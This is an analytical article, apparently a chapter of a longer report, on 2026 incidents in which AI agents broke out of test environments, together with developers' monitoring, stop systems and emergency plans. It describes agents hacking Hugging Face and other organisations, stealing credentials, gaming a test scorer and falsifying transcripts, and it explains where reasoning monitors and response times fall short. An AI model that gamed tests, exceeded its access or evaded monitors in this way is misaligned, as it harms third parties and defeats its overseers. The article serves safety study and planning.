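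About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. Some news accounts had instead described them as searching for the answers.

The break-in began at 04:38 on July 11, when an agent obtained internal settings from a Hugging Face server. Eleven and a half hours later, agents ran their own commands on the company's servers for the first time. Within another 13 hours, they had gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By the early hours of July 13, they were downloading private source code.

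Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be linked to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Agents had broken into another organisation's application on the cloud service Modal on July 9, before the Hugging Face breach.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, according to the public broadcaster KQED, and made it public on July 16. OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

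OpenAI found out separately on July 19, when it received an alert about agents attacking its own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the July attack. That was how the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

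OpenAI began stopping the test five and a half hours after the July 19 alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

Most of what is known about the missed signs comes from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on the company's technical report. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, but their review focused on July 7 to July 13 and did not cover how the company handled the incident.

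### Would newer monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI has since expanded monitoring that examines a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Based on a replay of the incident, the company says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI now aims to pause serious cases within about an hour of an alert, so that much warning should have been enough.

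A warning of "more than a day" might not have protected everyone. The break-in at the application on Modal came about 44 hours before the one at Hugging Face, so an alert 30 hours before the Hugging Face break-in would have been too late for the application.

OpenAI also ran the replay itself, when it already knew which behaviour to look for, and it says that hindsight improved its searches for this type of conduct. A replay of one known incident doesn't show how often the monitor would have raised false alarms either. Suppose a company runs 100,000 harmless tasks a day and its monitor raises an alert on one in 1,000. Staff would get 100 false alarms a day, which would take 50 hours to check at 30 minutes each. People who face that many alarms may start to dismiss them, and OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after a genuine alert on June 27.

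Anthropic ran a similar check on its own incidents. Its new monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. Another new type, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the most worrying case. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic found that this led the monitor to treat the case as having no real stakes. Monitoring written reasoning can therefore fail even when the model is not trying to deceive anyone.

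The September 20 incident is better evidence about OpenAI's detection because nobody had chosen it in advance. Detection took about 15 minutes, roughly a tenth of the time it took for the run to stop. California's lawsuit against OpenAI also alleges quick detection and a slow response.

### Searches of old records

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on July 21, Anthropic decided to look for similar cases among its own tests. It began on July 23, stopped its cyber tests the same day, and had found three incidents by July 24. It started to notify the affected organisations three days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest cases to April, months before the search began.

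In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Anthropic at first described stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of a database. It later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

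In the second incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure.

In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

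Those affected could not be relied on to notice the activity, since the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not detected it. The test runs involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had a good chance to intervene. Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring would have helped it find the problem sooner.

The company's first search also missed an incident. It had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the agents overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. In August, staff noticed the omission while gathering material for METR and found the January incident in that set. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

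A later, wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but the first search had missed one of the four, even though Anthropic was looking for this kind of event.

Meta has reported a similar incident. Kovacs writes in SecurityWeek that both Meta's and Anthropic's cases were tied to tests by Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers. Each case involved the same supplier's test environments, so they are not independent failures. This also makes prevention easier, because a better check at one supplier could protect several developers.

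The UK AI Security Institute's tests are different because, as Anthropic notes, the institute deliberately connected the models to the internet. A model acted against real targets in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), a rate that applies to that one hacking exercise and not to ordinary use.

### The delay in telling those affected

OpenAI took 54 days to discover that its agent had entered the Australian health portal and another 30 to tell the Australian government, a total delay of 84 days for the Australian authorities. The second delay matters because the organisation that runs a system can change its passwords, search its records and warn the people whose data it holds, which the developer cannot do.

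The seriousness of that incident is still in dispute. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports California's allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the complaint also mentions foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. The Australian authorities said that the agent reached no individual's personal data. Both allegations could still be true, since an agent may enter a database without opening its most sensitive records.

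Anthropic was faster once it knew, and took three days to start telling the organisations in its first three cases. OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it found the connection. Hugging Face had already ended the attack by then, so the message only helped to explain the incident.

### A spying campaign and a missing filter

Anthropic disclosed the best-known misuse case of the period in November 2025. It reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers gave the model false information about the purpose of the work. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating its extent, while closing accounts and notifying victims.

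This is a reasonably good result for monitoring of a hosted model, since the developer could see the activity and cut off access, though it came too late for the first victims. A developer has many chances to notice a pattern in a campaign against thirty organisations, but may have very few when an attacker needs to succeed only once.

The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology filters was a different kind of failure, because a filter that is switched off raises no alerts. The gap was visible in the company's settings from the first day, but someone had to check them to find it.

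A developer can find such a gap by regularly using every type of account to send harmless test questions that the filter should block. This takes little work compared with searching millions of conversations. It would also have shown clearly whether the filter was working, whereas the staff who saw the message board in June had to judge what it meant.

In nearly all these cases, there were signs before the developer understood that something was wrong. For Anthropic's test incidents, the Australian portal and the missing filter, detection took most of the time. In June and again in September, OpenAI detected the problem quickly but was slow to make the right decision. More monitoring would have helped much more with the first group than with the second.

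### Why these cases may mislead

The known incidents are those that someone eventually found. Incidents with the clearest signs are the most likely to be found, so the sample probably makes detection look easier than it is. Companies also don't publish everything they find. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly reported 27 cases. If so, the public had heard of about a third. No court has tested the claim, and the larger figure counts losses of control that OpenAI reported itself, which were not necessarily successful attacks.

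The harm was also small by the standards of catastrophe planning. Nobody is known to have died, and the affected organisations could fix the vulnerabilities and replace stolen credentials. Most of the cases occurred in tests or training, where models often ran without the safeguards that customers get. In an experiment after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This result comes from one type of test, run by the company itself, but it is a reason not to assume that public products would behave as the models did in July.

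Above all, these systems did not hide their activity very well. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four cases. OpenAI's agents discussed their plans on a message board and, in their reasoning, wrote openly about cheating. Investigators could reconstruct events afterwards because so much of the activity was in plain language.

The agents made some early attempts at concealment. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they worked on ways to falsify them. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not alter the records that its graders and monitors read, and that it saw little evidence of efforts to mislead human reviewers.

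A model that tried as hard to deceive its monitors as these agents tried to deceive a scorer might leave far less evidence. The 15-minute detection of September 20 therefore can't be used to estimate how long it would take to detect such a model. The eight months in Anthropic's slowest test incident isn't an upper limit either, because a model that hides successfully might never appear in a table like the one above.

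### Misconfiguration or warning shot?

The incidents support two accounts of what went wrong. The first is that people made ordinary mistakes with test equipment. Anthropic took this view in July, when it called its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company still believes that none of them would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

Anthropic later withdrew much of its July interpretation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers reran Mythos 5 with clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, the model wrote that harm was more likely but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as misaligned and reckless.

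OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents to occur together. But the company has also called it a "warning shot", TheWrap reports. Its agents got out by finding and exploiting unknown flaws, so an accidentally open connection cannot explain the incident. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe forbidden systems had become more common during one of the main model's training runs.

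California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, offers a third explanation, that the attack was the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The missed alerts support part of Bonta's argument because they show that people could have acted sooner, but by themselves they are little evidence of why people didn't.

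The configuration errors and the models' conduct were separate causes, and each made the other more harmful. A model that leaves other people's systems alone does no damage through an open connection, and effective isolation limits the damage a reckless model can do. Misconfiguration is a less reassuring explanation because the errors recurred. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems after the Hugging Face incident, but on September 20 another agent found a configuration error and got through.

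## What does a plan that assumes no warning contain, and what does it cost?

A developer that cannot count on a warning has to make its most important decisions before anything goes wrong. It should still monitor its models, since many dangers show signs, but its protection against the worst harms should not depend on someone noticing a sign and interpreting it correctly. The table lists eight elements of such a plan, with an example of each from OpenAI.

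| Element | What it replaces | Example from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in place before a capability is confirmed | Building safeguards after a test shows danger | In December 2025 it planned as though new models could pose a "high" risk |
| Treating "cannot rule out" as "yes" | Waiting for proof that a model has crossed a threshold | It paused some work on Astra 25 days before it confirmed the Critical level |
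| Review before internal use | Review only before public release | Astra had to pass alignment tests before wider use inside the company |
| Limited access at first | Release of every feature to everyone at once | A small group of testers got Astra's most advanced cyber features first |
| Authority to stop, agreed in advance | An argument during the emergency | Staff must pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
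| Systems that halt when oversight fails | Systems that run until someone stops them | Research models produce no output if the central stop system breaks down |
| Rehearsed emergency response | A written procedure that nobody has tried | Groups of its own models attack the barriers around its research systems |
| Recovery measures | The assumption that stopping the model ends the harm | It supports a duty to warn organisations whose systems its models break into |

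Acting before a capability is confirmed protects against capabilities that appear between tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's early pause on Astra may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. In this case the suspicion proved correct. But acting early becomes more burdensome as tests get weaker, because a test that every new model passes can no longer rule out a dangerous capability.

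### OpenAI's plan, stage by stage

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published a statement on how it combines these elements. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes four layers of protection. OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, limits the files, tools and networks it can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what the model does. If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone who can intervene. A model must pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage.

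During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains its strongest models behind three barriers. One restricts the model's permissions, another separates its work from the underlying computer, and the third cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. If monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work is supposed to stop automatically.

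OpenAI controls research so tightly for three reasons. The models have not finished the safety training and review required for release. Researchers also run much larger groups of agents than customers normally do, such as the 10,000 that worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. And a model in training takes a vast number of actions that nobody reviews individually.

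Before employees can use a model for ordinary work outside this isolation, OpenAI tests it for specific failures, such as getting around a security restriction. It also replays records of earlier work by Codex, its programming agent, to see how the new model tends to behave. The internal version has the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public one. Employees who use Codex must normally use Auto-Review, which sends risky actions back to them for a decision.

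The reliability of this review depends on its tests. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the hacking evaluation that had led to the break-in, and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, a pre-release version of Astra completed unrequested attacks in more than a quarter of runs. The two tests presented different temptations, so both results can be accurate. A developer with only its own test to go on would have had a much more favourable picture of Astra.

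After public release, many more people use the model, and some want to use it to do harm. Before release, OpenAI runs further tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and checks the alerts from internal deployment for changes in the model's behaviour. After release, AI agents and staff look for misuse across many accounts, which can reveal a pattern that no single conversation shows. Vetted defenders and life scientists can get access to stronger model abilities through separate programmes.

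Authority over these decisions stays inside the company. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The leaders also have to answer for the commercial cost of a delay, which is one argument for embedded evaluators. However, researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the evaluators' access too narrow.

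### Safety cases before training continues

A review between stages can miss a change that happens during a stage. Much of the concern is about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the score it gets. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before they continue any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model.

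Requiring it before *continuing* a run is useful because a model's behaviour can change during training. In one of the runs behind the July break-in, attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common as training went on, so an assessment made at the start would soon have been out of date.

OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. As an invented example, a safety case for one run might make three claims:

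- a model that gets through one barrier will meet another that fails for different reasons
- monitoring will detect a breach within 15 minutes
- staff or an automatic rule will stop the run within an hour of the breach

The developer would support these claims with simulated attacks and timed drills. An incident like the one on September 20, when the run continued long after the alert, would disprove the last claim even though detection worked. The developer would then have to fix the stopping procedure before continuing training.

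OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepts that they cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complex behaviour that is hard to predict. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that runs a model as an agent. Internal approval is a weak check if a safety case's writers and approvers overlook the same danger. Outside reviewers found this kind of gap in Google DeepMind's safety case, which had not accounted for harm from ordinary unreliability.

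### What a one-hour response covers

OpenAI's August targets for the most serious alerts, together with its November stop system, give this sum:

| Step | Longest time under OpenAI's targets |
|---|---|
| The monitoring system surfaces suspicious activity | No limit stated |
| The system issues an alert | 30 minutes |
| Staff establish that the alarm is false, or pause the activity | 30 minutes |
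| The model's output stops | 35 seconds |
| Total after the activity surfaces | 60 minutes and 35 seconds |

Even if the company removed the human decision altogether, the total response time would fall only to about half an hour. Responding faster than that would also require a faster alert.

In practice, the response can take much longer than the target. With 15 minutes for detection and the full half hour allowed for staff to decide, the run on September 20 would have stopped after 45 minutes. It continued for about another 105 minutes.

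Agents can also do a lot of damage in an hour. In July, they read OpenAI's stored passwords and other secrets at an average rate of about 170 an hour.

The one-hour response therefore helps with only some kinds of sudden harm.

| Kind of suddenness | Does a one-hour response help? | What else the plan needs |
|---|---|---|
| A capability appears between two tests | Only if the model uses the ability where monitoring can detect it | A safety margin, and safeguards that apply before the test result is certain |
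| A harm unfolds faster than people can respond | Yes, if the signs surface more than an hour before the damage becomes permanent | Automatic stops, and limits on what the system can reach |
| A harm builds for some time before anyone discovers it | Hardly at all, because the hour starts only when the activity surfaces | Complete records, regular searches of them, and checks that safeguards are switched on |

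Detection took 54 days in the Australian case, so cutting a one-hour response to zero would have shortened the whole delay by less than 0.1%.

Control Room, OpenAI's stop system, relies on an identification number given to each research job. The software that runs the models checks the number before producing any output, so once someone cancels it, the job gets no more output. But as CIOL notes, the rest of the job's software may keep running. A program that an agent had already written and started could therefore continue, and so could anything it had left on another organisation's computers.

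If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses every request, which engineers call "fail-closed". This design prevents a model from escaping control by disabling the stop system, but it also means every ordinary fault interrupts research. A system that works 99.9% of the time would still halt research for almost nine hours a year. Control Room covers only research, because OpenAI has separate ways to withdraw the models it offers to the public.

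### Emergency plans, drills and reports

Stopping a model is only one part of responding to an emergency. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the four phases in Chinese emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. China uses the same phases for natural disasters and epidemics, and its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

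Zhang and colleagues argue that the policies AI developers publish, which include capability thresholds and planned safeguards, fit the first two phases. They recommend that Chinese regulators require such policies, along with tests for catastrophic risks. They compare this work to fire-resistant building codes, which they consider more important for their purpose than fire escapes. Prevention is certainly better than escape, but a developer that expects no warning also has to plan for the possibility that prevention will fail.

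Chinese guidance from September 2025 covers all four phases for companies that offer generative AI services. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommends that companies review their response afterwards. Such levels can save time because staff do not have to invent a scale during an emergency. They help less when the early signs are ambiguous, as they were at OpenAI in June, because staff have to judge how serious the incident is before they can choose a level.

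One kind of drill is a tabletop exercise, in which the people who would handle an emergency talk through an invented one together. For instance, an alert comes in at 2 a.m. that an agent has reached the internet. The head of the research team wants the run to finish, the person with authority to stop it is on a flight, and after ten minutes the organiser announces that the agent has found a set of passwords. An observer records who makes the decision and how long it takes.

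OpenAI's incidents suggest that an exercise like this should test staff judgment. Staff let work continue after a genuine alert in June, misjudged the agents' message board in July and hesitated to stop a run in September. A test of the monitoring software alone would miss these problems.

OpenAI does regularly test its technical safeguards. Groups of its most capable models try to reach the internet or get through the barriers around its research systems. In July, OpenAI also replayed situations where a model had taken misaligned actions during internal use, and found that its new safeguards caught considerably more of those actions. These tests can show that a barrier or monitor works, but staff also need practice making decisions with incomplete information.

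**Reporting deadlines.** Zhang and colleagues describe several new deadlines for telling governments about serious incidents:

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
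| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | Five days |

The EU Code also specifies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so companies have less reason to delay reporting while lawyers examine the facts.

These deadlines are too long to help stop a fast attack. A report sent two days after the break-in at Hugging Face began would have arrived after the agents had started downloading private code. Early reports can still help governments warn other possible targets or coordinate the recovery. A developer can't report an incident it hasn't found, so a deadline alone would not have sped up detection in the Australian case.

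A report to a government may not reach the organisation whose systems are at risk. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 9, 2026) that developers should have to give an organisation prompt written notice when a model gets past its security and materially accesses, changes or destroys protected systems or confidential information. OpenAI told the Australian government about its agent's intrusion on September 10.

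Prompt notice helps with recovery, but nobody can recall a pathogen that is spreading or a copied model that criminals have shared. The plan therefore needs safeguards at other steps that lead to these harms. OpenAI supports a California bill, AB 1864, that would require companies that make DNA to follow federal screening standards. Screening can block an order no matter which model helped the buyer, even if the developer never learned what the buyer was planning.

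### What the precautions cost

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, although this varies widely between tasks. If the total supply of computing power is fixed, the monitored work would have to shrink by about 17% to make room, because every 100 units of work need another 20 for monitoring.

Developers also lose time to pauses. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that the company paused 25% of its production engineering projects so that engineers could help secure its systems.

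A pause can delay safety research too, since researchers often need the same models and computers. OpenAI tried to limit this by moving safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first.

OpenAI has also given up or delayed releases. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to IT之家, OpenAI accepts that its safety measures slow releases but expects them to give it more confidence when it does release a model.

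Users bear some of the burden when a false alarm interrupts legitimate work. A person using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that another company's software runs through OpenAI's API stops. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published how many false alerts have led it to stop research jobs, so outsiders cannot calculate this burden.

Such a plan also burdens defenders. OpenAI says that no system can guarantee complete prevention of cyber misuse without severely affecting defensive work.

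A careful developer that pauses its work may fall behind rivals that do not. The two pauses at OpenAI total about 25 days. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a rival that kept working at that pace would see task length grow by about 15% in that time. This overstates OpenAI's loss, because each pause covered only part of its work. But the losses from repeated pauses add up, and a company that falls too far behind may decide that it cannot keep pausing. OpenAI's framework already allows it to relax some requirements in response to a rival's release.

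### Is it affordable to plan for the worst?

A critic could argue that no company can prepare for a sudden catastrophe in every product and experiment. Almost any activity could conceivably lead to disaster, and a company that stopped for each possibility would never finish anything. Its customers would then move to less careful developers, which might increase the overall danger.

The cost is much lower if the strictest precautions apply only to harms that people cannot reverse. A simple rule for a single alarm is to pause when

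chance that the danger is real × harm that a pause would prevent > cost of the pause.

Suppose a pause costs $50,000. If it could prevent $1 million of repairable damage, it is worthwhile when the chance that the danger is real exceeds 5%. If it could prevent an irreversible harm valued at $10 billion, that threshold falls to one in 200,000. The company can therefore let staff investigate an unclear sign of repairable damage before pausing, but pause immediately for an unclear sign that a model is copying itself outside the company's systems.

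This rule can still lead to absurd results if someone assigns an enormous value to a barely conceivable disaster. Before applying the strictest precautions, a developer needs a plausible threat model with steps that lead from the activity to the harm. OpenAI's practice is similarly limited. In August it required its strongest isolation only for Astra, its cyber models and other cyber-related work. Lehane would likewise restrict national safety requirements to the few companies that develop the most capable systems and exempt small developers.

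But a developer may misjudge which work could cause irreversible harm, as OpenAI did when it underestimated the model that escaped in July. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concluded that "you should expect the unexpected". A company can reduce this risk by choosing safeguards partly based on what a system could reach. An agent that runs its own code close to an internet connection would then need strong isolation even if its test scores were modest. This costs more than protecting only the most capable models, but less than treating every use of AI as an emergency.

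### Slowing progress to gain warning time

Developers can gain time by responding faster or by slowing the growth of the danger. In the earlier safety buffer example, models reached the point of danger about three and a half months after the developer acted. If the length of task they could complete doubled every eight months instead of every four, the developer would have about seven months.

The extra time from slower development helps with capabilities that appear between tests, but it does not slow a cyberattack that has begun or reveal a harm already hidden in the records. The developer also has to use the time well, for example by finishing its safeguards or running slow but informative tests.

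On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, in a proposal written by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the limits would change as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be careful without falling behind.

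OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. This is a sensible place to start, because every part of the one-hour response depends on monitoring to detect the activity. According to Business Today, Brockman has warned that reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

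The proposal also needs a common measure of capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, and N is the number of pieces. If a model gives the correct piece a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

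Pachocki acknowledges that companies would have difficulty comparing these scores, according to Infocom, a Greek technology news site that cites TechCrunch. One reason is that models divide text differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1/16, for a perplexity of 16. Another splits the same word into two pieces and gives each a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. Both gave the whole word the same probability (1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16), but the second seems much better because its perplexity is lower. Developers can correct for this by scoring whole texts, if they all use the same texts and method.

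Pachocki also accepts that perplexity does not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious problem for a plan that assumes no warning, because better reasoning or tools could make a model dangerously good at cyberattack without changing its perplexity, and so without crossing the agreed threshold. Developers would have to rely on the other tests to detect this, and some of those can no longer measure the strongest models.

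Infocom reports the further objection that outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI published for its own models, because they come from its internal code. Another is that OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Such an agreement gives each developer a reason to report favourable numbers, so it would need independent measurement and a penalty for breaking the rules.

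Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation on the pace of frontier development a few hours before OpenAI published its own proposals. Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, and said no safety incident had prompted the decision. Novices spent eight weeks in the laboratory trial of 2025, so even a costly pause can be too short for the slowest tests.

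A law could bind every developer in a country, including those that would refuse a voluntary agreement, but not developers elsewhere. OpenAI observes that governments increasingly see the most powerful AI systems as a matter of national security and competitiveness. A government that fears falling behind another country has the same reason to avoid a pause as a company that fears losing customers. Lehane therefore calls for compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop, but countries would first have to agree on what to measure and let others check the results.
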